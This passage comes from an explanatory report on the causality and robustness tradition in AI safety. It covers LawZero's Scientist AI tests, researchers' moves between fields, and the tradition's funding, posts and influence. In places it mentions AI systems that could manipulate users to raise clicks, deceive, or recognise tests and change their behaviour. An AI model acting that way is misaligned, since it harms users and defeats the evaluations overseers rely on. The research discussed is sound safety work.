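| Training does not concentrate on dangerous Predictors (small C_bad) | Check whether information used in training, such as gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous | It predicts danger well |

The searches for dangerous networks could refute the argument but not confirm it, because failing to find rare networks does not show how rare they are. Almost no randomly drawn networks would have a low loss, so Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that can sample unusual states, or adding noise during training to explore more networks at a given loss. Researchers would have to use a harmless substitute for H, and a result for that substitute might not hold for a real catastrophe.

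LawZero plans two kinds of experiment, according to Wiblin. In the first, it would train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune existing open-weight models to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. The first is the better test of the safety argument.

The 2026 paper reports no results from any of these tests, and Potash's outside study covered only existing language models. Researchers could run a more direct test in a small artificial world where every source has the same false belief but a few measurements contradict it. They could then check whether the trained Predictor reports the belief or the truth.

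## Researchers who moved between causality, robustness and safety

Bengio built much of Scientist AI from tools he had worked on before safety became his main concern. Other researchers have brought causal or robustness methods into safety work. Some have moved into safety and largely stopped using those methods, while some safety researchers have taken up causal models. If a researcher keeps using the same mathematics after moving, that is some evidence that it suits safety problems; otherwise, the move shows only that people with this training can do safety research.

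### Bringing the methods along

Alexis Bellot is the clearest example. According to his CV, he did a PhD at Cambridge on machine learning for healthcare, then spent a year at Columbia working on causal inference with Elias Bareinboim. In May 2022 he joined Google DeepMind to work on causality, safety and alignment.

He changed employer faster than he changed research topics. None of the 31 publications on his CV, which runs to 2024, has AI safety or alignment in its title. One of them, written with Bareinboim and Kasra Jalaldoust, presents the method for bounding a predictor's error in a new environment. ML Anthology's publication list *Bellot, Alexis* adds the 2025 paper with Richens and Everitt on predicting agents from their behaviour. Both methods give the most extreme results allowed by the causal models that fit the data, the earlier one for a predictor's errors and the later one for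 an agent's decisions. Bellot now keeps a public list of open projects that combine causality and AI safety.

Atticus Geiger's methods also changed less than his aims. His *Research Highlights* include papers from 2022 on building causal structure into neural networks and on how real-world concepts affect language models. He writes on his website that he finished a PhD in linguistics at Stanford in 2023 and now focuses on alignment and interpretability. He leads the Pr(Ai)²R Group, which develops the theory behind interpretability research, including causal abstraction.

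Gendron describes a similar path in *Gaël Gendron*. He designed a language model made of separate causal modules and tested it on unfamiliar reasoning problems. He is now a senior research scientist at LawZero, where he works on Scientist AI. He gives no date for the move, but he was there by July 2026, when the safety argument listed him as an author.

Zhijing Jin wrote her PhD on causal inference and language models under Bernhard Schölkopf and Mrinmaya Sachan. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Zhijing Jin* lists her as a 2022 PhD fellow who uses causal inference to make language models more robust and to align them with human values. She has since become an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025), an interview by the European AI research network ELLIS, describes an AI agent she helped build that chooses and runs causal inference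 methods on a user's data. She also simulates societies of language model agents and measures models' political biases, and this work depends less on causal theory.

### From safety to causal models

Ryan Carey was interested in safety before he turned to causality. In his University of Oxford profile, *Ryan Carey*, he wrote that he had long been interested in problems such as obedience and the manipulation of users, and had increasingly noticed that causal models could describe them. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), he recalls discussing Judea Pearl's causal models with Tom Everitt in 2019.

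In late 2020 Carey, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Everitt, of DeepMind, founded a working group to study AI systems' incentives with causal models, according to the institute. One of the group's first papers gave rules for finding incentives in a causal graph. For example, suppose a system's recommendations affect a user's opinions, which affect how often the user clicks. If the system's utility depends on clicks, it may benefit from changing the user's opinions. If the arrow for either effect is missing from the graph, the system can't raise its utility that way.

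Carey's thesis ends by discussing where causal models of incentives succeed and fail as models of AI safety.

Francis Rhys Ward and Matt MacDermott took up causal models as doctoral students at Imperial College London. Their early profiles at the Safe and Trusted AI CDT, where both trained, describe other methods. Ward's lists reinforcement learning, game theory and symbolic AI, and MacDermott's mentions safe reinforcement learning and alignment. In 2023, according to the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward and Everitt helped write a formal definition of deception, and MacDermott, Everitt, Richens and others published a causal definition of an agent.

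### Leaving the methods behind

Ward has since co-written two of the 2026 papers discussed earlier, the theorem on eliciting latent knowledge and the safety argument for Scientist AI. He now directs research at Arrow, a safety non-profit in London. MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, says in *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)* that he is most excited about technical governance and "model organisms", which are models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw to study. MacDermott left research at LawZero for grantmaking and joined the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in January 2026, according to its page *Matt MacDermott*.

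David Krueger comes closest to being a robustness researcher who moved into safety and left his methods behind, but he was concerned about safety from the start. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, he says he entered AI because he worried about its effects on society, especially existential risks such as human extinction. He still spent part of his PhD on risk extrapolation, the method that penalizes unequal errors across environments. Krueger (2021), in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, says that safety was not his main reason for choosing that project or the three others in the thesis, and that he came to see their relevance to alignment "in retrospect".

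He then co-wrote the first experimental work on goal misgeneralization, which still examined what a system does after a distribution shift but did not use risk extrapolation. According to *David Krueger*, published by the Canadian research organization CIFAR, he later worked at Cambridge and as a research director at the UK AI Security Institute. He has held a CIFAR chair at the Montreal institute Mila since 2025, and his work now includes outreach, governance and advocacy.

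Krueger's doubts about technical solutions help explain this change. In the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, he says alignment can improve but probably not enough to make advanced AI existentially safe, so people will have to agree not to build or deploy some systems. In his thesis, he recounts a thought experiment from his work with Andrew Critch in which everyone wakes up a million times smarter. This represents every AI system suddenly doing exactly what its user wants. Institutions that restrain destructive competition might then collapse because people would quickly find ways around them.

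None of these people started in causality or robustness without an interest in safety, then moved into safety and stopped using their earlier methods. Such careers may be common but hard to find, because a former causality researcher who now tests language models for hacking skills, for example, has little reason to mention causality in a biography.

### Why they moved

Bengio knew the arguments about AI risk for years before he acted on them. He told Wiblin that he had been exposed to them for more than a decade, had read Stuart Russell's book in 2019 and had heard them from his student Krueger. He also sat on the jury for Krueger's thesis, whose introduction explains how AI could lead to human extinction.

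In October 2026, he published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it, he says he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. When ChatGPT came out, he realized AI was much more advanced than he had assumed and decided to devote his life to reducing its risks.

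In the interview, Bengio adds that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion such as wanting to feel good about one's work. Love for his children moved him instead. He then talked to people who thought AI would be fine, hoping someone could reassure him, but no one did.

Causality doesn't appear in either account of why he changed his mind. In April 2026, he said his first ideas for Scientist AI had come almost two years earlier, well after ChatGPT's release. Carey was also concerned about safety before he took up causal models. Neither case supports the idea that studying causality leads people to worry about AI.

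The others give more general reasons. Jin writes about potentially catastrophic risks from misaligned superintelligence. Ward calls himself an effective altruist and longtermist in the Future of Life Institute's *Francis Rhys Ward*, and says AI is probably the most important influence on humanity's long-term future. MacDermott says in the institute's *Matt MacDermott* that AI could transform the world and that safety research could affect whether the result is good or bad.

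The institute had asked all of them why they cared about existential safety, so they naturally answered in those terms. More ordinary motives also played a part. MacDermott told his doctoral centre that studying alongside other students made a PhD more enjoyable, and Carey found causal models "interesting in their own right".

Bengio's letter is also meant to persuade people to leave AI companies. But he had told much the same story in the interview six months earlier, when he was mainly explaining his research. His account is good evidence of his own reasons but only weak evidence of why others stay. Wiblin objected that people on both sides explain away their opponents' views as irrational, and that this rarely persuades anyone. Bengio agreed that the arguments need answering one by one.

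### Skills that carried over and skills they had to learn

Experimental design carried over well from robustness research to safety research. Krueger tested risk extrapolation on the coloured digits, and the CoinRun experiment has the same structure. In both, two rules succeed during training but give different results in testing.

Researchers also brought the formal modelling of distribution shift into AI safety, as in Bellot's two papers. The Scientist AI design's requirement that future variables share their mechanisms with past ones comes from the same tradition.

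Robustness researchers also learned to distrust benchmark gains after many methods failed to beat ordinary training on DomainBed. Krueger extends this distrust to alignment in his thesis, arguing that a high benchmark score is often a good sign of a system's capabilities but not of its alignment. Benchmarks can also keep researchers working on the wrong problem. Krueger describes how Ian Goodfellow, who helped start research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network), later argued that the field had focused too narrowly on one version of the problem. Goodfellow proposed a broader agenda, but other papers had cited it only 12 times by the end of 2021.

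In ordinary OOD research, a system succeeds if it is accurate in the new environment, whatever concepts it uses. Krueger argues that alignment also requires the system to generalize as people intend. When a system that outperforms people on familiar data disagrees with them on new data, it may have learned something they missed, or it may have generalized wrongly. Developers can trust it more easily if it uses concepts they understand.

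The tolerance for error also differs. A classifier that recognizes 99% of its own mistakes would be excellent for most purposes. Krueger gives the example of an AI system that decides whether code is safe to run. If the code could create a dangerous AI system, approving it even once might cause a catastrophe.

Researchers also had to learn to specify a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm and how. Robustness research often lacked one. Krueger cites Gilmer and colleagues, who argued that the common claim that adversarial examples endanger security had no plausible threat model behind it, despite a very large literature on the subject. A capable AI system, unlike a shifted hospital dataset, may recognize when it is being tested and change its behaviour.

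Most of the early methods were developed on small problems, while safety researchers increasingly study large language models. Krueger's Future of Life Institute profile lists new questions about such models, including whether they suffer from spurious dependencies. Jin and Gendron had less to learn because they had worked with language models before their current posts. For Bengio, the gap is partly in engineering. He told Wiblin that LawZero needed more research engineers and computing power to turn its theory into a working system.

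### Routes into safety work

Supervisors introduced some of these researchers to safety and gave others the freedom to pursue it. Jin told ELLIS that Schölkopf and his institute trusted her to develop her own direction even when it "wasn't widely recognized". She now supervises students, including Rohan Subramani, who founded the safety group Aether, according to her lab's *Jinesis AI Lab Newsletter*. In Montreal, Krueger also influenced his teacher, Bengio, although his warnings did not change Bengio's work at the time.

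Ward and MacDermott came to causal models by collaborating with Carey and Everitt's group. This kind of move is easy, because a student can write one paper with a safety group without changing university or giving up a thesis topic. Researchers who move this way can also leave easily.

Jin held a fellowship during her PhD, and Ward completed a summer research fellowship either before his PhD or early in it. Krueger and Ward now mentor fellows at MATS.

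Google DeepMind hired Bellot directly, and LawZero did the same with Gendron and MacDermott. When Krueger set up his group at Cambridge, he looked both for people who cared about the problem and for people who understood machine learning. That approach lets a robustness specialist enter the field without having done safety research.

In his letter, Bengio questions one version of this route and now urges safety-minded researchers to leave frontier companies. He accepts that company staff have more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that safety teams there are not slowing a dangerous race enough. Several of the researchers in this section have instead started or led their own organizations, including LawZero, Arrow and EuroSafeAI, a non-profit led by Jin.

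### Those who stayed, and the size of the sample

Several leading researchers appear to have stayed in their field. Schölkopf was still at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2025, and his clearest link to safety research is through Jin. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz followed invariant risk minimization with DomainBed, a test for image classifiers. Bareinboim continued to develop the theory of transferring causal knowledge between environments.

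Others have contributed to safety without leaving their jobs. Locatello, who helped prove in 2019 that hidden variables cannot be identified from unlabelled data, co-wrote the 2026 study of whether sparse autoencoder features are identifiable. According to the University of Chicago, Victor Veitch is a professor there, does research at Google, and works on both causal inference and safe AI. Such cases are harder to document than moves, because few people publish their reasons for staying in a job.

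The ten careers described here are also closely connected.

| Researcher | Dated step | Connection to Bengio or Everitt |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Founded LawZero in 2025 | – |
| Tom Everitt | Co-founded the causal incentives group in late 2020 | – |
| Ryan Carey | Co-founded the same group | Worked with Everitt |
| David Krueger | Co-wrote the goal misgeneralization paper that appeared at a major conference in 2022 | Studied under Bengio |
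| Alexis Bellot | Joined Google DeepMind in May 2022 | Wrote a paper with Everitt |
| Gaël Gendron | At LawZero by July 2026 | Works with Bengio |
| Francis Rhys Ward | Began work on AI risk in 2019 | Worked with both |
| Matt MacDermott | Joined Coefficient Giving in January 2026 | Worked with Everitt and at LawZero |
| Zhijing Jin | Began a safety fellowship in 2022 | Her supervisor wrote with Bengio |
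| Atticus Geiger | Finished his PhD in 2023, then focused on alignment | None documented |

Apart from Bengio and Everitt, six of the eight had studied or worked with one of them or joined Bengio's organization. Their careers may therefore reflect the influence of these two well-placed people more than anything about causality or robustness as a field.

These ten selected careers show that researchers can move between causality, robustness and safety, and that some methods carry over. They cannot show how common such moves are, because nobody has counted the researchers who stayed in their original field. They also cannot show that training in causality makes someone more likely to enter safety work, or better at it. To find out, someone could take everyone who published a causality or robustness paper at a major conference in 2021, do the same for another branch of machine learning, and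 compare what the two groups were working on five years later.

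## Whether this tradition has lasting posts, money and influence in alignment

Individual researchers have moved between causality, robustness and safety, but a research tradition keeps its place in a field only if the work can go on without those particular people. Five tests help to judge whether this one can:

- Secure funding: funders have promised money for several years, preferably from more than one source.
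- Permanent posts: there are jobs that continue when a particular grant ends.
- Training: students learn the methods and apply them to safety problems.
- Use by others: researchers outside the tradition, including those at frontier companies, rely on its methods.
- Independence: the work would survive the departure of any one prominent founder.

By late 2026, the tradition's clearest gain was funding, but the largest sum went to one organization, Bengio's non-profit LawZero, whose work is only partly about causality.

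### LawZero's money

LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers when Bengio launched it in June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. Its backers included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, the research organization of the former Google chair Eric Schmidt. Be Giant reports a starting sum of $40 million, presumably the same amount in Canadian dollars.

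That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. It did not disclose the amount. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero had by then raised more than US$35 million in total.

Governments then began to offer LawZero support. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's kind of research as a potential area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). Canada and Germany announced the funding in September.

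| Date | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US$30 million in donations | More than a dozen researchers |
| August 2025 | Over US$35 million raised in total | – |
| February 2026 | Canadian letter of intent, with no amount | Campaign to grow to over 200 |
| July 2026 | Donated computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA | About 40, with hopes of 100 within a year |
| September 2026 | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | – |

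LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which sets a ceiling but promises no minimum. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, also reported the amount as a maximum, but gave no split between the two countries, end date or conditions. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote instead that LawZero had secured C$300 million.

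If the governments pay in full, they will provide roughly six times what donors had given by August 2025. How secure this makes LawZero depends on how long the money must last, and the dates are missing. Over five years, it would be C$60 million a year, or C$200,000 for each of the 300 staff LawZero eventually hopes to have, to cover salaries, offices and computing. That would fund a large research laboratory, but it would not cover the billions of dollars that Wiblin thought a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost.

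LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing. Part of the computing will be in Canada, where LawZero has partnered with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero (2026) had already said that NVIDIA's donation would help it train and evaluate components of Scientist AI at scale.

LawZero is safer with two governments, several foundations and a chip maker as backers than it would be with only one of them, but government support depends on politics. Solomon described the investment as a way of strengthening Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", and the February declaration was mainly about computing, research, commercialization and skills. A later government could pursue the same goals through other organizations. Riehl notes that LawZero has said its non-profit status is meant to protect it from market and government pressures. That protection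 will be harder to maintain if two governments supply most of its budget.

LawZero could also earn money, but as of July 2026 its managers had not decided what to sell (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Their immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models, but they could also build their methods into other companies' models or eventually offer their own model. Patriquin cites a market research firm's forecast that annual sales of AI trust, risk and security products will reach US$21 billion by 2035. Such forecasts are unreliable, and LawZero does not expect to demonstrate its first working products until 2027.

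Concentrating so much money in one place puts the wider tradition at a disadvantage, because a fund open to competing proposals can keep many small groups running, including some that disagree with Bengio. Canada's AI safety institute has also supported shared research, but on a much smaller scale. According to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, the institute promised $1 million for a research collaboration, one three-hundredth of the most that LawZero could receive.

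### How much of LawZero's work is causal

Funding for LawZero helps causal research only to the extent that LawZero does such research. Its plan for Scientist AI is closely connected to causal research, because the system is meant to average over causal models. But when LawZero summarizes its research for the public, it emphasizes probabilistic reasoning, contextualization and consequence invariance.

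Its recruitment gives a similar impression. The advertisement *Senior ML Research Scientist* mentions frontier models five times but never mentions causality. It calls for experience training or adapting these models, for example in transfer learning or domain adaptation, which both aim to apply what a model learned in one setting to another. Experience with probabilistic graphical models, which include causal graphs, is one of two options under a preferred skill.

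The advertisement fits an organization that needs people who can make large models work, and it draws more on robustness research than on causal theory. But one advertisement is weak evidence, since an employer may use broad terms to attract more applicants. LawZero has also hired Gendron, who built a language model out of causal modules.

The distinction will matter if the causal parts of the design prove difficult. LawZero's funders are paying for AI that is safe by design, and neither the Canadian minister's statements nor the Gates grant ties the money to a particular method. The 2026 version of Scientist AI already dropped the separate world model that was meant to write out causal theories. If a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model worked well enough, LawZero could concentrate on that and probably keep its funders.

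Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told Patriquin that his staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That attitude is sensible for an organization with a safety mission, but it means that either LawZero or causal methods could succeed without the other.

### Posts in companies and universities

LawZero's senior research post appears permanent, with a pension contribution and no stated end date, but it depends on the organization's continued funding. LawZero is also hiring quickly. If it grew from 40 people to 100 in a year, most of its staff would have been there less than a year, and a delay in government payments would be harder to absorb.

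Google DeepMind is the other main employer. Everitt and Bellot, who have both worked there on causality and safety, kept publishing theorems about causal models and agents through 2025. The company can pay researchers for as long as it wants, but it can also reassign them. Its interest in these theorems may have little to do with safety, because they also suggest how to train more capable agents.

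The Causal Incentives Working Group shows that a research group can easily lose an institutional home, and that the loss may matter little. Carey, one of its founders, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the university closed in 2024. The group's mathematics remained in use, for example in the 2026 theorem by Friedl and colleagues. There is clearer evidence that the methods were in use in 2026 than that the group was still active.

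Tenured university posts are usually the most secure. Schölkopf's institute in Tübingen has supported causal research for many years. Veitch, Krueger and Jin also have academic posts, though Jin is an assistant professor, a rank that normally comes before tenure.

Krueger's and Jin's posts give safety research a lasting place in two universities, but do not guarantee one for causal methods. Professors choose their own subjects, and both now rely less on the methods of their doctorates. LawZero's Berlin office could strengthen the link to German causality research, although Fortin mentions no plan to work with Tübingen.

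### Students

Causal representation learning has a steady supply of students because it is an academic field in its own right, independent of safety. Magliacane was teaching a university lecture on it in 2026. Training in how to use it for safety is less consistent. Ward and MacDermott got that training through the Causal Incentives Working Group, but both have since turned mainly to other work, and the fellows whom Krueger and Ward mentor may not study causal methods.

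LawZero is well placed to recruit students. It began inside Mila and has its offices in Mila's headquarters, and many of its researchers have connections with the institute, according to Riehl. LawZero's *Team* also lists academics at Berkeley, Stanford, Toronto and two Montreal universities. These contacts could lead to joint supervision, but the list does not show how many students are learning Bengio's methods. The mathematics of Scientist AI became public only in 2026, so few students can have written a thesis on it yet.

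The tradition therefore trains many people who could work on safety, but relies on a handful of supervisors to interest them in it. This is less secure than a doctoral programme with its own places and courses, because it can end when one supervisor changes jobs.

### Who else uses the methods

Outsiders have adopted this tradition's ideas most in formal safety research. Friedl and colleagues needed the exact definitions that causal influence diagrams allow to turn an informal argument about honest reporting into a theorem. In interpretability, other researchers have both used and criticized causal abstraction, which suggests that it has spread beyond its inventors.

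Training methods have been harder to transfer. Wang and colleagues had to change risk extrapolation before it made a language model safer. Google DeepMind used causal ideas in Crome, a method for training reward models, but using a larger model improved the reward models more than Crome did. Much routine work on language models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, sparse autoencoders and inoculation prompting, uses neither causal graphs nor comparisons between environments.

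LawZero's plans also show that its method is far from everyday use. In July 2026, LawZero vice-president Catherine Saine told Patriquin that she imagined working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build LawZero's core methods into their models, though no such arrangement existed. LawZero's team page lists the heads of the evaluation group METR and the AI oversight company Transluce, as well as the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio's project is evidently well connected to the organizations that test frontier models, but that does not mean they use its methods.

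References to causal influence diagrams, invariance across environments or identifiability would be better evidence of this tradition's influence than counts of the words "causal" and "generalization" in companies' system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models) or in calls for research proposals. The evidence would be especially good if a company had used one of these concepts to decide how to train or release a model. Word counts would be a poor measure because both words are used so broadly. Engineers call any language model that predicts text from left to right "causal", and interpretability researchers describe the effect of editing an activation as causal whether or not they have a causal graph. "Generalization" is even less specific, since nearly every machine learning method aims for it.

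One reasonable reading of this record is favourable to the tradition, because theory often reaches practice indirectly. A developer who varies the position of a coin, or assigns prompts to judges at random, is applying a lesson from causal and robustness research, even if they don't cite it. On this reading, the tradition has a well-funded niche and gives others a language for stating their problems precisely.

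The less favourable interpretation is that developers could have learned those lessons from ordinary experimental design. Random assignment is much older than causal representation learning, and testing a system in varied conditions is common sense. The tradition's invariance penalties, identifiability theorems and methods for learning causal graphs are distinctive, but they have had little visible effect on how companies align their models.

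The second interpretation is the better account of training. The first is more convincing for theory, where a general appeal to good experiments could not replace the definitions. A researcher who wants to prove that no behavioural test can distinguish two goals needs exact definitions of a goal, a test and a distribution shift.

### Work that could continue without Bengio

LawZero has taken sensible steps to help the organization outlast its founder, Bengio. Ramadori, who previously ran the Montreal company BrainBox AI, is co-president and handles much of the management. LawZero appointed a board that includes Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, and John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, was the first member of LawZero's advisory council. If Bengio left, these people could keep paying staff and negotiating with governments.

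Replacing him as a scientist would be harder. LawZero's job advertisement says that its scientific direction is "based on new research and methods proposed by Professor Yoshua Bengio". He is also central to its public appeal. Riehl, Hemmadi, Fortin and PYMNTS all put his name in their headlines. Funders attracted by his reputation might give less under a successor.

The technical knowledge is already spreading to others. Fornasiere and Richardson are lead authors on LawZero's overview of Scientist AI and also worked on its study of whether language models detect disturbances to their activations. A group outside LawZero training its own version of the Predictor would be better evidence of independence, but Potash's outside study tested only existing models.

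Causal influence diagrams and causal abstraction depend less on any one person, because several groups have already extended or challenged them. Causal representation learning is even more secure, because researchers in medicine, biology and other sciences would have reasons to pursue it even if nobody in AI safety did.
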